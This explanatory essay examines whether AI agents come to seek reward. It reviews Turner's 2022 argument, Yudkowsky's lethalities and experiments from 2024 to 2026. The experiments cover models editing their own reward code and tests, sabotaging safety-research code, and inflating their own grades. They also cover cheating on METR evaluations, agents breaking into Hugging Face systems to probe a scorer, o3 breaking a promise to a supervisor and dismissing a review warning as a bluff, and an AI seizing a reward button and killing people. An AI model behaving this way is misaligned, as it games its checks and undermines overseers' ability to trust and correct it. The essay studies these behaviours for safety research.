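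Turner expects AIXI to optimise reward because it scores plans by adding up predicted rewards. He does not expect the same of a search that relies on a neural network's evaluations, and suggests that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's thinking at run time is search. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), replied that anyone with access to something like AIXI could build a reward maximiser directly. Turner agreed, but did not think advanced AI would come from such hand-coded planners.

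Even a model-free method may train a *critic*, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. One commenter thought the critic used to train a language model might develop a very general representation of whatever earns reward. He was not very worried, because he expected developers to give such systems goals of their own long before that happened.

Byrnes expects powerful AI to plan, but he agrees with much of Turner's account and mainly wanted him to state it less strongly. He thinks planning agents tend to want noticeable things in the world that have come just before reward, rather than the reward signal. If the reward comes from a big red button on the wall, the agent will probably want someone to press the button, and will seize it if it can.

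*Reward button alignment* develops this case into a deliberately bad plan for controlling an advanced AI. The developers connect its reward function to a physical button and press it a few times, so that the AI comes to want more presses, much as a person can get hooked by the first few doses of an addictive drug. They then offer to press it again in exchange for an app or a better solar cell. The problem is that the AI will want to seize the button and wipe out anyone who might interfere.

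This is the most dangerous form of reward seizure, but the agent need not care about the number its reward function produces. It would behave like a reward optimiser until someone cut the wire behind the wall, and it might then keep guarding a useless button. So Turner could be right that trained agents seldom want reward as such, and some of them could still do what Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared from reward maximisers.

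### What the list of lethalities claimed

In his 2025 retrospective, Turner wrote that prominent thinkers in 2022 had confidently forecast doom based on reward optimisation, and had seemed to assume that reinforcement learning would lead to it by definition. His example was Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" (MIRI's *AGI Ruin*), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. It appeared in June 2022, the month before Turner's essay.

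Five consecutive items deal with what training instils. Yudkowsky often writes of a *loss function*, a measure of how badly a system is doing, which training is meant to reduce. It works much like reward with the sign reversed.

| Item | Yudkowsky's claim |
|---|---|
| 16 | Training hard on an exact loss function does not create an AI that goes on pursuing that loss function in new situations |
| 17 | Nobody has a general way to put particular goals into a system, or to check that they are there |
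| 18 | A reward signal is not a reliable measure of good behaviour, because an AI can also raise it by deceiving or replacing its operators |
| 19 | Nobody knows how to use rewards and sense data to make an AI care about particular things in the world beyond them |
| 20 | An AI that perfectly learned and maximised the rewards people assign would kill them |

Item 16 directly contradicts Turner's description. As evidence, Yudkowsky pointed out that people do not explicitly pursue the spread of their genes, the same example Turner used a month later against the selection argument. He thought this failure alone was enough to defeat whole categories of safety proposals whose designers assumed that an AI would adopt whatever goal they trained it on.

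The later items do describe an AI that seizes its reward. In item 19, it kills everyone and keeps control of the "reward button forever after". But item 18 makes this danger conditional with the words "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal", where *inner-aligned* means that the AI has adopted the goal its training rewarded. The claim in item 20 that the AI would kill people is also conditional. Yudkowsky was arguing that designers would be in trouble either way, because they don't know what the AI wants if training fails to instil the reward as a goal, and the AI has a reason to take over the signal if training succeeds.

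Turner had some basis for his reading. In item 19, Yudkowsky also claims that, insofar as current methods work at all, on paper they can only align an AI with sense data and reward. Turner disagrees because he thinks that reward can align an agent with things in the world if it strengthens the right computations, so he does not regard a reward-seeking AI as what success would look like. In a separate remark that Turner quotes, Yudkowsky says that killing people and taking a reward button would maximise reward, but adds that training does not create good inner alignment.

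In a detailed reply of January 2023, Turner quoted item 16 and objected to its evidence from evolution, because he thought that the way human brains turn reward into values was a better guide to AI. He also asked how anyone could make an agent care about its sense data and reward when nobody knows how to make it care about anything in particular, which is nearly the same point that items 16 and 17 make.

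Turner's comments under Yudkowsky's list were mostly about other matters. Replying to item 19, he pointed out that getting a mind to care about the real world must be possible, since the human genome does it millions of times a day. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that Yudkowsky had already granted in the list that this was possible in principle, and that the hard part was choosing what the mind would care about. In another comment, Turner wrote that reading the list had made him more optimistic, because he realised how many of the classic arguments were "secretly vague analogies and intuitions about evolution". That is a serious criticism, but not the same as saying that Yudkowsky assumed agents would maximise reward.

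### How common the mistake was

Yudkowsky is a poor example of the mistake, but others may have made it. Hubinger thought that most serious alignment researchers already understood the difference between the reward used in training and the goal of the trained system. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had said explicitly that nobody knew how to make an agent optimise a specified reward function. One of Hubinger's co-authors said he had often told people not to expect wireheading unless the agent had the opportunity to wirehead during training.

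Turner replied that the paper still called reward an "objective", and that he kept meeting people who accepted the distinction when asked but forgot it when they reasoned about something else. He mentioned a senior researcher who made this mistake in private correspondence and then acknowledged it. After rereading the older post "Utility ≠ Reward", however, he conceded that at least some thinkers had understood the point before him.

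Ngo suggested that the disagreement was partly about words. A learning algorithm optimises reward in the sense that it favours policies that earn more of it, just as evolution favours genes that spread, but the policy it produces may have some other goal. Ngo thought that if Turner asked researchers about the algorithm and the policy separately, most would give sensible answers.

Other evidence supports Turner. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay on LessWrong, said he had made the mistake himself until he read it, though he still thought it quite possible that future models would be well described as optimising for reward. In machine learning more widely, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a common belief that a model trained to maximise a reward will act in a way that optimises it, and calls this the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption".

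Turner's most prominent example is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner reports that Bengio claimed in a talk that trained policies will by default maximise reward outside the situations they were trained in, and cited the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne on the next slide. Another commenter suspected that Bengio meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward. Turner was fairly sure Bengio meant that the policies themselves would maximise reward, although Bengio later seemed to retreat from the claim.

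If Turner's account of the talk is accurate, Bengio clearly made the inference Turner was attacking. But Bengio gave the talk after the essay had appeared, and he was not one of the classical AI-risk writers, so the talk is weak evidence of what they had predicted.

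## What trained language models have done, 2024 to 2026

In 2022, Turner and his critics argued mostly from thought experiments. Language models have since produced behaviour that people cite on both sides. Developers first train these models to predict text that includes many discussions of AI and reward, and then use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks such as coding.

### A reward function within reach

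In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model the chance to edit the code for its own reward function, in an environment it had never trained in. They had first trained it on a series of tasks that it could cheat on in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could mark unfinished items on a checklist as done.

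The model trained on the whole curriculum rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 per cent). In 7 of those trials it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. It would have done so about 137 times at the first model's rate, so the curriculum clearly made a difference. Retraining a model not to cheat on the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, and adding training in harmless behaviour did not prevent it.

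In his 2025 retrospective, Turner cites this experiment as support for his view, but gives the figure as 8 in 33,000, which is well below the total of 45 and closer to the 7 trials in which the model also changed the tests. The discrepancy hardly affects his argument, because a model that pursued high reward above all else, and had recognised that it could set its own reward, should have done so far more often than once in 700 trials.

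However, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that the files these models altered were not used in their actual training. Editing them could not raise a model's real reward, so training never reinforced the edits. The experiment shows that cheating on easier tasks occasionally generalizes to reward tampering without any practice at tampering, but it does not show what a model would do after an edit had raised its real reward.

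### When production training rewards cheating

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when its training rewards cheating. They taught a pretrained model about some ways to cheat at programming, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, for example by making the test program report success without running the tests. This example is near the border between specification gaming and tampering, because the reward depends on that program's report.

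Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12 per cent of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, even though it kept cheating.

The model got no reward for the sabotage, so a desire for reward doesn't obviously explain it. The effect of the instruction is also hard to reconcile with the idea that reward alone determines a model's goal, because the same cheating got the same reward with or without the instruction. The effect fits Turner's account better, since he expected a reward's effect to depend on what the network was computing when the reward arrived. But this is little reassurance about safety, because a model can become dangerous through specification gaming without wanting to wirehead.

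OpenAI ran some of the same evaluations on a version of o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and found no misaligned behaviour (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, 2026). That version had seldom cheated successfully during the part of its training that OpenAI examined, so the two findings are compatible.

### Paying a model by its own grade

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested something closer to wireheading in the strict sense by letting two small language models set their own reward. In each round, the model did a task and graded its answer from 0 to 1. The grade was the reward in one version of the training, while in another the model still graded itself but an external measure of accuracy set the reward.

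Africa and Ting first prove that an ideal agent would inflate its grade. They assume that one action always brings the maximum reward of 1, while honest work brings at most *r*, which is less than 1. For any discount rate γ:

Q(tamper) − Q(task) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r > 0

Q is the expected return from taking the action once and choosing optimally afterwards. The discount rate doesn't matter here because the agent can tamper at every step, whatever it has done before. The discount rate mattered for the can-collecting robot because its owners scrapped it after one press of the button.

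The trained models behaved much as the proof predicts. On a summarising task, Llama-3.1-8B soon gave itself grades of about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When it did not grade itself, its accuracy reached about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward, and by about 0.55 when it did not, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On the easier task of classifying film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the answers right.

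Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, so a model that happened to give itself a high grade became more likely to do it again, whether or not it had learned that the grade was its reward. Turner had already accepted that reinforcement learning can teach a model to control its reward when doing so takes a single step that the model tries in every round, and the experiment confirms this.

Being able to tamper can also stop an agent from learning the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes small reinforcement learning agents, not language models, whose capped reward imitated a need that can be satisfied. In the DoorKey grid world, 71 of 80 training runs solved the task when the agents had no way to tamper. When the same runs included a tampering action, only 2 did. On a harder task, all 20 runs succeeded without the tampering action and none did with it, a bigger drop than the experimenters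 had expected.

### Cheating on evaluations in 2026

Specification gaming has become common enough to interfere with attempts to measure what models can do. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. The answer depended on how METR scored the cheating:

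| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallowed, and this definition does not include the model's motive. METR was also evaluating the model, not training it, so a high score could not lead to reward in the technical sense. Saying that the model cheated for reward means assuming that it treated the score as its reward or acted as though it were still in training.

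METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if future models showed less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They judged that the agents broke in mainly to understand the evaluation's scorer, and less to steal the answers. Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR by then, had earlier imagined a model that works out what its raters reward.

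This looks more like the classical forecasts than a boat circling for points does, because the agents targeted the process that judged them. But many of them had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Those agents had no honest way to pass, so their behaviour cannot show whether they would have preferred a pass to doing the task. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to take that risk.

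### Three kinds of evidence about motive

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (2025) defines a motivation by the actions it favours. A reward-seeking motivation favours whatever the AI *believes* will lead to high reward. An observer who sees only the action, and not the belief behind it, can often explain it in several ways. The can robot again shows the difficulty:

| What the engineers observe | Explanations other than wanting reward |
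|---|---|
| The robot tips out its bin and collects the same cans again | Training reinforced this trick, and it has become a habit |
| The robot rewires its counter | Training reinforced the rewiring, or the robot is protecting its present goals from further training |
| The robot reasons, "This will get me more points" | It is imitating text about robots, or it wants the points for some other purpose |

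Specification gaming is the weakest evidence of the three that a model wants reward. It shows that the model has learned something its designers did not intend, and the trick may work only in one kind of task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested language models in simple grid worlds, calls such failures a structural consequence of optimising imperfect objectives with capable models. Even if this is right and engineers should expect more gaming, it does not follow that the models will target the reward mechanism.

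Tampering is better evidence of reward-seeking, because the model has interfered with the reward mechanism. The evidence would be strong if the model gave up the task to tamper, had never been rewarded for tampering, and had nothing else to gain from it.

Talk of reward in a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether the model values reward for its own sake. Turner lists that as one of four possibilities. The model may instead be using "reward" loosely for doing well, it may have picked up the idea from text that AIs think about reward, or it may want reward as a means to something else.

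OpenAI found that explicit reasoning about reward and oversight increased while it trained o3 to be more capable, before any safety training. The model began to mention "watchers" and a "scoreboard" that were not part of the task. In one evaluation with an impossible programming task, this kind of reasoning appeared in 62.1 per cent of samples late in this stage of training, and still appeared in 58.3 per cent with the released version.

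In another evaluation, which tempted the model to falsify records, the same kind of reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the late stage and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell whether the model had begun to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped mentioning its graders. It also said the reason for the misbehaviour was "not directly interpretable" from what the model wrote.

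### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, built a test described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is based on the idea that if a model seeks a high score from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its output, then changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behavior.

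Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy read that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and checked which quotation marks each one used. They taught the preferences through training because a model might have recognised preferences stated in the prompt as a test and behaved accordingly.

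The comparison needs two parties with opposite wishes. In early trials with only one party, models often inferred that the others must want the same thing. The measure is:

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is the share of answers that have a given feature when the grader wants it and the other party does not. R₂ is the share when the other party wants it and the grader does not. A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader more than the other party. Using logits lets the experimenters compare features that start out common with those that start out rare.

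Højmark and his co-authors checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It usually identified the right party, except that on three of four evaluations it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

They then tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of training, all before its safety training. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew as training went on. The other parties' influence relative to one another changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to instructions from anyone.

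The most striking result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The formula gives a Δ of about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one.

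This is much better evidence of motive than a count of cheating attempts, because the model and the task stayed the same and only the model's beliefs changed. But breaking the promise also got the task done. The model had to choose between satisfying the grader and being honest. It did not have to choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward, which is the choice Turner uses to define a reward optimiser. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" more broadly, for any tendency to act on beliefs about what a grader rewards. They say their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid being modified.

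They also acknowledge that the upward trend comes from a single training run, that most tasks were short and simple, and that the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the product OpenAI released.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test in which the model has to output a number. The instruction asks for one kind of number, but a hint suggests that the grader rewards another. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when told that people would review its reasoning, after dismissing the warning as a bluff.

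This comes closer to choosing reward over the task, although the model does not tamper with anything. Some researchers concluded that the late version simply wanted reward in the task at hand. Someone who worked on the test disagreed in the comments and wrote that "we can't tell what it is". A model with a long-term goal might seek reward just as often, to get through training with that goal intact.

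### Habits and flexible pursuit

A sceptical essay, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author thinks the misbehaviour people meet in everyday use is mostly reflex. For example, a model will readily agree when a user says they dislike exaggerated claims of success, but it keeps exaggerating. A model trying to please the user, or even a gullible judge, should have stopped. Its behaviour is more like that of the robot that kept pressing its button after the engineers had disconnected it.

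Someone who had worked on the o3 experiments replied that evidence against this view was mounting, and cited the study of changed beliefs. The essay's author answered that he already accepted that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, and that his claim was about when they do so. The exchange was heated, but the two positions are compatible if a model pursues its grader's approval flexibly on tasks that resemble its training and follows fixed habits elsewhere.

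Models that have learned to cheat offer some evidence against a purely reflexive account. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. Højmark and his co-authors gave these models the same invented documents, which did not mention editing tests. On one choice of coding style, the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. A narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why the cheating versions shifted more.

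### What Turner concedes and predicts

In his retrospective, written before the 2026 results, Turner stands by the central claims of his 2022 essay. He describes the cheating observed up to then as "basically pure specification gaming", which the essay was not about.

He still thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A model's reasoning may sometimes involve reward from the start, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. The model may also have been trained on text claiming that smart AIs always try to get reward, infer that it is a smart AI, and behave accordingly. Language models have also proved easier to steer than he expected, so he thinks a developer who wanted a reward optimiser could probably make one, perhaps just by telling the model to be one.

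What he does not expect is for a reward optimiser to emerge without anyone trying to make one. He turned this into two predictions that evidence could prove wrong. The first would fail if a credible published result showed a system trained with reinforcement learning that met all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward without completing the task over completing the task without a higher reward. It does so more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks.
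- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete a task does not count.

The second prediction would fail only if the first failed and there was also evidence that the behaviour did not come from imitating text about AI. Researchers could provide that evidence by replicating the result in a model that had never read such text, or by showing that the behaviour persisted after they had reliably removed the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI. A credible analysis tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone would also count.

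None of the experiments and incidents described here meets the first set of conditions. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, but it did so to finish the task and did not interfere with the reward mechanism. Africa and Ting's models controlled their reward, but the experimenters had given them that control and never offered them a choice between the task and the reward. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to interfere with the scorer, but many had no achievable task to give up.

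The conditions are so strict that Turner's predictions could hold even if models became steadily more focused on their graders. A model that always did what its grader rewarded, even when this harmed its users, would not meet the conditions unless it also tried to influence the reward signal. The second prediction bears more directly on the classical arguments. If a model took control of its reward because it had learned from text that AIs do this, the forecast would have come true for a reason that Bostrom and Yudkowsky never gave.

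### Why some researchers expect more of it

Højmark and his co-authors expect reward-seeking to grow because developers are using much more reinforcement learning, and working out what the grader will reward helps in almost any training task. Models are also getting better at recognising their own situation, which makes this strategy easier to find. Once a model has adopted it, further training may not remove it, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward can score as well as one that shares its developers' aims.

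A comment on *Physics of RL*, an attempt to model these dynamics, adds that a general habit of thought may become dominant because so many tasks reinforce it. If a model trains equally often on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind can be reinforced in at most 1 per cent of training, while thinking about the grader might help in all of it. Turner used the same reasoning about mazes and sonnets in 2022. The argument assumes that what a model learns about graders in one task carries over to the others, and the results from o3 give this some support.

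Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) accepts much of this argument but doubts that reward is a special case. It says training might equally produce an AI that wants developers to deploy it, whether or not this brings reward. Such an AI would give up reward to stay in use, and developers would find it harder to detect. The essay says it is far from certain that any motive of this kind will emerge. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) judges that current models' misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles what such motives would produce.

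*Fitness-Seekers* also describes an experiment that would give an AI a choice close to the one in Turner's first prediction. Developers would offer the AI real control over its own weights and training inside an isolated system, and describe the offer truthfully. An AI that cared only about its reward in the present task should set that reward to the maximum, even if it understood that the developers might then refuse to release it. But the AI may not believe the developers, and if they respond to each failure by training it to pass, it may learn only to distrust the offer.
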